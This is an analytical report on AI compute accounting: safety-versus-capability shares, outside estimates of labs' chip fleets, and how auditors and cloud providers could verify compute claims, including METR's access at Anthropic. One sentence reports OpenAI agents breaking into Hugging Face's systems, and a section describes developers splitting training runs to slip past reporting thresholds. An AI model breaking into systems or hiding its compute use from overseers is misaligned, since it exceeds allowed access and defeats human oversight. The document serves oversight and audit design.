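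Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot give a crisp definition of capability research. They argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from compute it has classified as non-capability. This is reasonable for a cap on capability research, where failing to count capability work is the dangerous mistake and counting some safety work as capability research is acceptable.

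The strict rule is less reasonable for a promise to fund safety research. Suppose the example laboratory gives its research team the full 20% of its compute, and half of the team's work also makes models a little more useful. The laboratory could report only 10% as non-capability research, although it had kept its promise. To raise that figure, managers might favour safety projects with no practical use over ones that could improve the company's products. The non-capability figure could also include research that isn't about safety, such as studies of AI's economic effects. A laboratory could avoid much of this trouble by reporting work that serves both purposes as a separate category, which readers could then add to either side.

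For its safety floor, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring publication instead of classifying. This would still require a log, because someone has to establish how much compute each published result used. Otherwise, a company that used one million GPU-hours on a paper could claim ten million and use the other nine million for something else.

Under another of the group's options, the government would order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, and could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. An inspector would then have to distinguish running models for customers from everything else, instead of judging the purpose of an experiment, which is harder. But safety research that needs its own training runs would also stop.

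### Anthropic's week in July

The safety shares that Anthropic published in September 2026, about 6% of its research compute and 12% of the part that AI systems drove, cover only the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted compute as capability research when the work advanced safety and capability equally. This suggests that a project mainly about safety could count as safety work even if it helped capabilities slightly. Dean and Larsen would count the same project as capability research, so their rule would probably produce a figure below 6% from the same records. The difference depends on how much research serves both purposes.

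Press accounts gave the 12% three incompatible meanings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* and Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* account for two of them.

| Account | What the 12% measures |
|---|---|
| Soni, Mint and Business Today | Safety work as a share of the compute for AI-driven research |
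| EconoTimes | AI-driven research as a share of all AI research compute |
| Ghaffary | The top of a range of 6% to 12% of computing resources that went to safety monitoring |

The meaning in the first row is the most likely, since three accounts agree on it. Ghaffary adds that the share depended on the type of research, which is also consistent with this meaning.

The two definitions can give very different figures for AI-driven research. Suppose Anthropic used 100 million GPU-hours for research that week. With the EconoTimes definition, AI-driven research took 12 million of them, and the amount of safety work within those hours is unknown. With the more likely definition, 12% of the AI-driven research hours were safety work. Safety work took 6 million hours in total, so AI-driven research took at most 50 million. Ghaffary's wording also changes the base from research compute to the company's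 computing resources. If research used half of those resources, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the total.

Anthropic's announcement also said that Claude, the company's AI model, "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. None of this shows how many chips the tasks used, so the 26% cannot be read as a share of compute.

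A percentage should therefore never appear without its numerator and denominator. The invented allocation in the earlier table shows how much choice a company has if it omits them:

| Numerator | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capability research | All compute except idle chips | 4.3% |
| Non-capability research | All research | 5.9% |
| Non-capability research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
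| Non-capability research and misuse classifiers | All research and misuse classifiers | 11.1% |

A company could describe any of these as its safety share without stating a false number.

Anthropic's caveat that safety work often needs less compute is true of some research, but it is also convenient for a company that gives safety a low share of its compute. Readers could judge the caveat better if Anthropic published the share of its researchers who work on safety alongside the share of compute. If a laboratory had 20% of its researchers and 6% of its research compute in safety, its safety researchers might be short of chips, or they might be doing work that needs few. Data on their unmet requests for compute would help distinguish between these explanations.

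### Why OpenAI's figures don't compare

OpenAI's figures from the same summer measure other things. OpenAI introduced new safety monitoring after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is absorbing the cost instead of charging for it.

OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring and Anthropic's 6% figure for safety research are not directly comparable, so they don't show that OpenAI uses more than three times as large a share of its compute for safety. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute of the work it covers, it makes up 16.7% of the combined total, and a smaller share of the whole fleet if some work goes unmonitored. Monitoring is also an ongoing use of compute, which Dean and Larsen log separately from research, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of research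 compute. A company could use a lot of compute for monitoring and very little for safety research, or the reverse.

OpenAI has also described how it moved chips between models. On 7 August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and moved it into more secure environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models fell from about 25% of the workloads in OpenAI's analysis to about 11%.

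OpenAI classified these GPUs by model, not by purpose. The chips that Astra gave up may have gone to safety research, capability research or customers, so the change is not evidence of a larger safety effort. It does show how much an allocation can change in a week, so Anthropic's single week in July may not have been typical. The safety share would have been lower than usual during a large training run and higher just after one ended. Anthropic says it will publish its measurements regularly, which would make unusual weeks easy to spot.

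### A common standard

Anthropic wants other laboratories to publish comparable figures, but Business Today reports that the company acknowledges they have no standard method for producing them. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI systems did. Dean and Larsen's method carries the same risk because AI systems would do some of the sorting.

For the figures to be comparable, companies would have to agree on the reporting period, the base, and how to treat research that serves both safety and capability. They would also have to publish GPU-hours for each type of chip. Otherwise an outsider adding up their compute might have to leave some of it out, as CSET did with the US research pilot.

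Casper and colleagues identify three difficulties for any accounting standard: deciding which activities to count, setting the reporting requirements, and letting the standard change as technology does. Their itemised report, which lists each activity with its purpose and compute, would suit a company-wide allocation as well as a single model. A reader who disagreed with a classification could move that item to another category and recalculate the share. Revisions to the standard are more of a problem for a multi-year promise, because a change in definitions could itself raise or lower the company's share. As with conversion ratios, the company should report one period under both the old and new versions.

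The right categories also depend on the policy the figures are meant to support. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a conditional slowdown. The first step would be to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and to set a threshold for them. A company that crossed the threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff to running models and building applications, or to research that makes further automation safer, including research that strengthens society's defences.

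To report on that policy, a company would have to separate research that AI systems carry out from research that people do, as well as capability research from non-capability research. The links between agents and jobs in Dean and Larsen's log would make the first distinction possible. The two proposals would sometimes classify the same project differently. Teaching a model to find software flaws so that the software's owners can fix them might count as strengthening society's defences under the IFP's proposal, but Dean and Larsen would count it as capability research because the model gets better at finding flaws.

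Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for broader disclosure because automated research could speed up AI progress with little warning, and much of the best information about that research is inside the companies. The article calls for companies to be more open about how much of their research they automate, how they manage the risks and what incidents occur.

A standard should require totals as well as shares. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI itself caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Once he allows for that, AI's part falls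 below 50%. One model he uses is:

Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubled research labour and the company also doubled its research compute, progress would be twice as fast. Doubling labour alone would make it only 46% faster.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. If companies published their total compute, that inference could be replaced with a measurement. Publishing only percentage shares would not be enough, because research could stay at 68% of a company's compute while its fleet tripled. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their totals secret, although outsiders can already estimate them roughly.

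## Estimating a company's compute from outside

An outsider can estimate a company's total compute from the electrical power of its data centres or from what it spends on computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents such estimates for five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The estimates cover the chips each developer can use, whoever owns them. OpenAI is the best test of these methods because it is the only developer of the five to have published its power capacity over several years, and figures for its spending also exist.

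### From power to chips

OpenAI's reported capacity roughly tripled each year to a projected 1.9 gigawatts for 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster if only it had more compute*. Epoch AI treats the 1.9 gigawatts as a year-end figure and adjusts it in three ways before converting it into a number of chips.

The first adjustment is for rounding, which could put the figure off by up to 50 megawatts in either direction. That is 3% of 1.9 gigawatts, but 8% of the 2024 figure and 25% of the 2023 figure. The second is for what the figure covers. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant the computing equipment alone and a 10% chance that it meant whole buildings, in which case the equipment would draw much less. The third allows for other errors in OpenAI's number and raises it by about 4%. The result is an estimate of 1,950 megawatts for the computing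 equipment, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

Epoch AI then uses Nvidia's sales to infer which chips OpenAI added each year, since OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips. In its example, Nvidia sells a million H100s needing 1,500 watts each and a million A100s needing 1,000 watts each in one year. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts that year, Epoch AI would count 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s, matching each chip's share of the power needed by all the chips sold. Each year's chips stay in the total because OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts.

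Epoch AI assumes that chips take 1.5 to 6 months to install. Nvidia started selling its more efficient Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so a longer delay means fewer of them were running a year later. OpenAI would have had 1.34 million H100s if all 1,950 megawatts powered H100s, or the equivalent of 2.36 million H100s if they all powered GB200s. With Epoch AI's estimated mix of chips, the median is 1.74 million H100-equivalents and the 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

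### From spending to chips

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 total by a GPU-hour price would give the average fleet for the year, which was much smaller than the fleet in December. Epoch AI therefore estimates how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of the year.

In a simplified version of the calculation, spending grows by the same percentage every month. Yearly totals that rise 2.4-fold then imply a rate of about $24.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. The price can be $1.70 per GPU-hour, the one-year H100 rate for October 2025:

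$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.64 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's full model, which allows for a range of prices and growth patterns, has the same median and a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Using the $16.3 billion directly would have given only 1.09 million.

The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI cites three-year contract rates from August 2025 that work out at about $1.30 per H100-equivalent for both the H100 and the GB200. At those rates, OpenAI's money would have rented 2.14 million H100-equivalents.

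The two medians for the end of 2025 are only 6% apart, but the estimates are not fully independent. When Epoch AI published an earlier version in May 2026, it thought OpenAI meant equipment power partly because that agreed better with the spending estimate. If OpenAI meant power for whole buildings, the power estimate could be up to 30% lower.

### Where the two routes disagree

For the end of 2024, the estimate based on power is 384,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate based on spending is 506,000, or 32% higher. Their 90% intervals overlap (276,000 to 485,000 for power and 297,000 to 773,000 for spending). Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because it requires fewer assumptions.

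Older contracts at higher prices could explain the difference. In the simplified calculation, OpenAI was spending $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024, which would pay for 506,000 H100-equivalents at about $2.30 an hour each. A customer still paying the 2023 price of about $3 an hour would get only 388,000 for the same money. Or most of the growth in 2025 may have come late in the year, in which case OpenAI was spending less than $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024.

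The power-based and spending-based estimates differ more on growth than on the 2025 total. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold during 2025 when estimated from power and 3.2-fold when estimated from spending.

The power-based estimate of Anthropic's compute starts from OpenAI's claim that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about 52% of this power. Trainium2 provides 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's Nvidia and Google chips. The median estimate is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the median by only 15%.

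By this estimate, Anthropic had about 75% as much power as OpenAI. But it reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests several possible causes for this difference. Anthropic's prospectus, which came out after the September estimates, helps test the first.

If Anthropic added most of its chips near the end of 2025, its spending for the year would understate its December fleet. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. Tom's Hardware gives $2.33 billion for the first half, which leaves $5 billion for the second, or $10 billion a year. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports spending of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter. That leaves $3.35 billion for the first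 quarter, or about $13.4 billion a year. Anthropic was therefore probably spending around $12 billion a year when 2025 ended, about half of OpenAI's rate. Late growth explains part of the gap, but much of it remains.

At $12 billion a year, 1.19 million H100-equivalents would cost $1.15 an hour each, a third less than the $1.70 in the OpenAI calculation. A fleet with so many cheaper Trainium2s and TPUs could plausibly cost that little, although Amazon and Google may keep much of the saving.

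Trainium2 performs less computation per watt than Blackwell, so Anthropic's compute is 68% of OpenAI's when measured in H100-equivalents, compared with 75% when measured in power. This adjustment closes only a little of the gap.

Anthropic pays for the chips that serve its models through other companies' clouds, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10% of its compute. OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft. This difference raises Anthropic's spending relative to OpenAI's, so it can't explain why that ratio is so low. A difference in what "power" covers could explain the gap. If OpenAI's figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic covered whole buildings, and those buildings drew 1.4 times as much power as their equipment, the equipment would have used 1 gigawatt. That is 53% of OpenAI's power, which is close to the spending ratio.

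### How far to trust a rival's estimate

OpenAI made its estimate in an April 2026 memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). The memo argued that OpenAI had a lasting advantage, and both companies were moving towards public offerings, so OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's compute and overstate its own.

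But that motive doesn't explain the gap, because if OpenAI understated Anthropic's power, the true figure was above 1.4 gigawatts, even further from the estimate based on spending.

Some outside evidence supports the memo. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents in Trainium chips at Amazon's Indiana campus and a Mississippi site it probably also uses. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is believable. The memo also predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. In *Future in motion*, a New York Times article based partly on 14 people with knowledge of Anthropic, its investors and industry experts, Muppidi and Huang report that the company expected more than 3.5 gigawatts that year.

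Epoch AI uses a midpoint of 1.4 gigawatts, with a range of 1.0 to 1.9, which seems about right. The memo is good enough to rank the two companies roughly, but it would be weak evidence that Anthropic misstated its own total. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because it gives neither gigawatts nor the split between chip types.

### Which chips belong in the total

Even with an exact count of chips, estimators can disagree about which company's total should include them. Including the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's total from 1.74 million to nearly 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI leaves them out because OpenAI neither paid for nor controlled them, but it counts the chips that serve Anthropic's models on partners' clouds toward Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for those. Two companies with the same number of chips serving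 their models could therefore have different totals. An outsider who also adds up the cloud companies' fleets may count the same chips twice.

Laboratories inside larger companies are harder to measure. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 69% of them were running. Google's cloud business, with about half of the company's machine-learning compute, also serves DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses. The other half includes search and advertising as well as DeepMind's research. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

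3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents

The two DeepMind shares are largely guesses, so the 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The estimate for Meta depends on how many chips the company uses to recommend posts and advertisements rather than to work on frontier AI. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI laboratory gets about half, with a range of 33% to 80%.

An estimate of the compute a company has for its own use has to subtract the capacity it rents out. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in its Colossus data centres by mid-2026, but Anthropic was renting about 280,000 of them in Colossus 1. That leaves at most 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, since Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's contract with Google would take about 280,000 more, starting in October.

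Contracted sites that are not yet running do not belong in the total either. In its memo, OpenAI said it had identified more than 8 gigawatts of capacity, over four times what it had at the end of 2025. A supplier's accounts can sometimes show how much of a contract has started. Meta agreed to pay the cloud company CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. In early 2026, CoreWeave's revenue was running at $8 billion a year, and only two customers accounted for more than 10% of it. Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta was paying at most 10%, or $800 million a year, which is about a third of the full rate.

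### What an outsider can test

These methods can expose a badly wrong total. Suppose OpenAI had claimed 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if every chip were a GB200, the equipment would need about 2.5 gigawatts, 30% more than OpenAI disclosed. At $1.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, the chips would also cost $44.7 billion a year, nearly twice its estimated spending rate. OpenAI could pass the power check by disclosing a false figure, but its spending, its suppliers' accounts and satellite images of its data centres would also have to be consistent with that figure.

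An outsider would not detect smaller misstatements. The example laboratory's 100,000 H100s need about 145 megawatts and cost $1.75 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour. With evidence as good as Epoch AI has for OpenAI, an outsider's 90% interval would be about 72,000 to 126,000 chips. If the laboratory left 20,000 chips out of its total to make its research team's share look larger, the claimed 80,000 would be well inside that interval, though a claim of 50,000 would be outside it.

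An outsider can test growth claims in a similar way. Epoch AI's intervals for OpenAI allow growth of 2.6-fold to 7.9-fold during 2025, even if the errors in the two years went in opposite directions. A claim of tenfold growth would be implausible, while claims of threefold and fivefold growth would both fit the intervals. The real limits are probably narrower, because some errors affect both years and cancel out, such as a wrong guess about whether the figures include buildings. A growth claim also has to specify a unit. OpenAI's power rose 9.5-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity rose about 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

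Power and total spending cannot show how a company divides its compute, but financial accounts sometimes help outsiders estimate the broadest split, between developing models and serving them. Epoch AI infers from reported figures that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and half for serving its models. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that serving customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

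Financial accounts rarely separate safety research from capability research, and both can run on the same chips. If the example laboratory moved its research team's 20,000 H100s to capability research, its rental bill would stay the same and its electricity use would barely change. Even leaving the chips idle would not change an estimate like Epoch AI's, which counts available chips, whether or not they are in use. An outsider can therefore check roughly whether the laboratory has 100,000 H100s, but needs the laboratory's own records to find out whether the team got 20,000 of them.

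## Auditing a compute report

An audit of a compute report starts from the laboratory's own records, which the auditor must then verify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous third-party verification of its claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says auditors have to check that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company isn't using any compute they can't see. The second check is necessary because a log of 100,000 chips could be entirely accurate while the company uses another 10,000 that were never in it.

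### From the claim to the conclusion

Suppose the example laboratory reports that its research team received 43.8 million GPU-hours in one quarter, or 20% of a total of 219 million.

The auditor and the laboratory should agree on what the claim means and how large an error would make it false before anyone looks at the data, because afterwards each side will know which answer suits it. If the laboratory reports a share of 20% and the tolerance is one percentage point, a true share of 19% passes and 18% fails. The 30% margin that the European Commission allows for training estimates would be far too loose, since the team could get 14% while the laboratory reported 20%.

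The auditor then looks for missing capacity by listing every chip that the laboratory owned or rented during the quarter, with its type, location, and start and end dates. Chips left out of the report are probably missing from the laboratory's own inventory too, so the auditor should also work from purchase records and leases, and ask suppliers to confirm directly what they delivered. In the example, a cloud provider confirms that it rented 4,000 GB200s to the laboratory through a subsidiary. At $2 per H100-equivalent hour, these would cost about $44 million a quarter, so the payments should appear in the group's accounts even though the chips were not in the report.

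Next, the auditor compares three kinds of record. Invoices show the hours the laboratory paid for. The log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, shows which jobs ran, where and when. Power records show roughly how busy the chips were. If the scheduler's log lists all the chips in a hall as idle but the meters show the hall drawing full power, somebody is probably running jobs that the log doesn't record.

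This comparison reveals hours from the wrong period and hours counted twice. Here, the team's total includes 2 million hours from before the quarter began. It also counts 1.8 million hours twice, because when AI agents launched experiments, the laboratory recorded the experiments' hours under both the agent and the experiment. Adding up the hours for each chip's serial number exposes double counting, since no chip can run for more than 24 hours in a day.

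The auditor also recalculates the conversions using the ratios that the laboratory fixed before the quarter. The 4,000 GB200s supplied 8.8 million GPU-hours, which convert to 22.2 million H100-equivalent hours at a ratio of 2.53.

The last test is for work in the wrong category. The auditor samples 59 of the team's jobs and finds that three were for a customer product, which suggests that about 5% of the team's hours are miscategorized.

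| Correction | Team's hours (millions) | Laboratory's hours (millions) | Team's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 43.8 | 219.0 | 20.0% |
| Missing capacity | 43.8 | 227.8 | 19.2% |
| Wrong period | 41.8 | 227.8 | 18.4% |
| Double counting | 40.0 | 227.8 | 17.6% |
| Conversion of the GB200s | 40.0 | 241.2 | 16.6% |
| Wrong category | 38.0 | 241.2 | 15.8% |

Each correction lowers the share by a percentage point or less, so each error alone would have been within or close to the tolerance, but together they make the claim false.

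The auditor should state the uncertainty in the conclusion. Three errors in 59 draws are consistent with a true error rate from about 1% to 14%, which puts the team's share between 14.2% and 16.4%. Even the top of that range is well below 19%, so the auditor can reject the claim without knowing the exact share. The auditor should also list any sites nobody inspected and any supplier that didn't reply.

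Readers also need to know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification meant to withstand deception. A review of one quarter's records is much closer to AAL-1.

### How many jobs to examine

To sample in proportion to compute, the auditor picks GPU-hours at random from the log and examines the jobs that used them. If 5% of the hours are in the wrong category, each draw has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The chance of finding at least one error is:

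30 draws: 1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

59 draws: 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

The sample of 30 projects that Dean and Larsen suggest publishing would miss an error of this size about one time in five, whether the misclassified hours belong to one huge training run or to a thousand small experiments.

To check a minimum for safety research, the auditor should sample from the hours that the laboratory labelled as safety research, since the laboratory benefits from counting other work in that category. To check a cap on capability research, the auditor should sample from all the hours that the laboratory did not label as capability research.

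But the calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every misclassified job on sight. That is reasonable for a missing invoice or a duplicated serial number, but not for research code, because the same evaluation program can serve either kind of research. The classification depends on how the researchers use the results, which they may have decided in a meeting or may not have decided yet. The auditor is also unfamiliar with the codebase, and the people who could explain it work for the company being audited.

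| Misclassified jobs the auditor recognises | 30 draws | 59 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79% | 95% | 59 |
| Half | 53% | 78% | 119 |
| One in five | 26% | 45% | 299 |

An auditor could estimate the recognition rate by having a colleague mix in jobs whose correct category is known. If the auditor gets half of these wrong, 59 clean draws are much weaker evidence than they seem. Drawing more jobs helps only with errors that the auditor has some chance of recognising, so it may be better to spend longer on each job. The auditor can use the links in the log to find which later jobs used an experiment's output. If a dataset from a "safety" experiment was used to train the laboratory's next model, the auditor has a reason to question the label, even if the code seems to fit it.

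### What cloud providers can confirm

When a laboratory rents its chips, the supplier has its own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that regulators use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as financial regulators require banks to keep records and verify their customers' identities. At a minimum, providers have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. From these, a provider could probably work out whether a job is training or inference and how much compute it has consumed. Heim and colleagues call the second task compute accounting.

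A provider could confirm the number of chips, the hours and perhaps the utilisation for the research team's 20,000 H100s, but not that the team was doing safety research. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider can't currently verify what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data. The provider's evidence is therefore strong for the chip list and the hours but weak for the categories of work.

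Evidence from a compute provider is also only as independent as the provider is from the AI company. Some AI companies run their own data centres, and others have close partnerships with the cloud companies that supply them. Heim and colleagues want the duties of a compute provider to apply equally to a company that supplies its own compute. That would close a loophole, but the auditor would still be relying on what the company reports about itself.

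A developer could split up a workload to stay under a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this "structuring", a term from finance for breaking a large payment into smaller ones that banks don't have to report. A developer might divide a training run over time, spread it across accounts or providers, or disguise it as another kind of work.

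When a training run is split among several providers, each may see nothing unusual. If five providers each supply 2.4 × 10^24 operations towards the same model, each sees less than a quarter of the EU's threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10^25 exceeds it. Detecting this requires combining the providers' records, so Seferis and Fist assume that providers verify their customers' identities and report large workloads to each other or to a central body. These reports could use customer codes instead of names. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs. Providers already collect most of the data the method needs, such as the hardware requested, network traffic and energy use, but they share it only to a limited extent. Seferis and Fist see that obstacle as more political than technical.

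They conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical, based on an analysis of scenarios under these assumptions. They don't claim to stop every hidden run. The aim is to make a run that a developer would want to finish within 18 months take three years or more, by which time other developers will have moved far ahead. This aim is reasonable while the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, since they would be 125 times larger after three years. It is less reassuring under a fixed cap that everyone else obeys, because a model finished after three years could still be the most capable in the world.

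### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen estimate that the further audits they propose could hold the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. They base this estimate on reasoning about possible attacks and the defences against them, and nobody has tested it on a real company. They also write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

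Even if the estimate is right, whether a 6% error is small enough depends on the commitment. Suppose the error is 6% of all compute. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. With that error, a company could use 21% and still appear to comply. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the company's capability research would be about 18% faster than it would be at 15%. Much of the slowdown would remain. But the same error would make a reported 4% for non-capability research almost meaningless, because the true figure could be zero.

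### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent example of what outside access produces. METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the acceleration AI itself had caused. This was not a compute audit, so METR did not check how many chips Anthropic had or whether each team got its share.

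uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, describes what METR's staff had access to between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, on the compute used for training in different areas, and on the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They also saw its forecasts and interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

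Access also let METR check whether faster growth in training compute had caused the speed-up, which outsiders could only guess at. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that it had not. That doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection, which is about compute for research more broadly, including experiments.

Readers can check much less than METR could. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

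A reader can still compare METR's conclusions with Anthropic's published policy, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She judges from the public text that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". But no reader can recalculate the factor of two from the original data. METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

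Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the exact causes of the acceleration would be commercially damaging and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons are plausible, but the commercial one would also apply to evidence that merely embarrassed the company, and readers can't tell which reason led to each deletion.

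METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report added that the company might plausibly exceed that factor overall, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold, which someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

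Redaction should be less of a problem for a compute audit, because the auditor can publish that 4,000 chips were missing without revealing what ran on them. If the laboratory wants to keep its total compute secret, the auditor can still report that the team's share was 15.8% instead of 20%.

### Independence and liability

According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment avoids one conflict of interest, that of an auditor paid by the company it examines. But METR has no legal right of access, so it needs companies to keep inviting it. Even so, in May METR (2026) publicly judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated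 research, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a long period. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. It does not name compute allocations among those areas. McCandlish says the acceleration assessment was separate from this arrangement, and its redaction terms were much broader.

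UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

In a compute audit, the main benefit of embedding evaluators would be that they could check the scheduler on any day. They would notice if the laboratory gave the research team its chips just before the quarterly report and took them back afterwards. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but it is weaker, because bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't ask them to leave. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also become reluctant to accuse them, which is a reason to rotate evaluators and have a second organisation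 repeat some of the checks.

Legal liability gives a company a reason to report accurate figures even when no auditor is checking. Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test of this incentive, because US securities law makes companies liable to investors for material misstatements in a prospectus. Cotra quotes its statement that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but almost no later event could prove that statement false. It would be much riskier to state falsely that the research team received 20% of all H100-equivalent hours in a named quarter.

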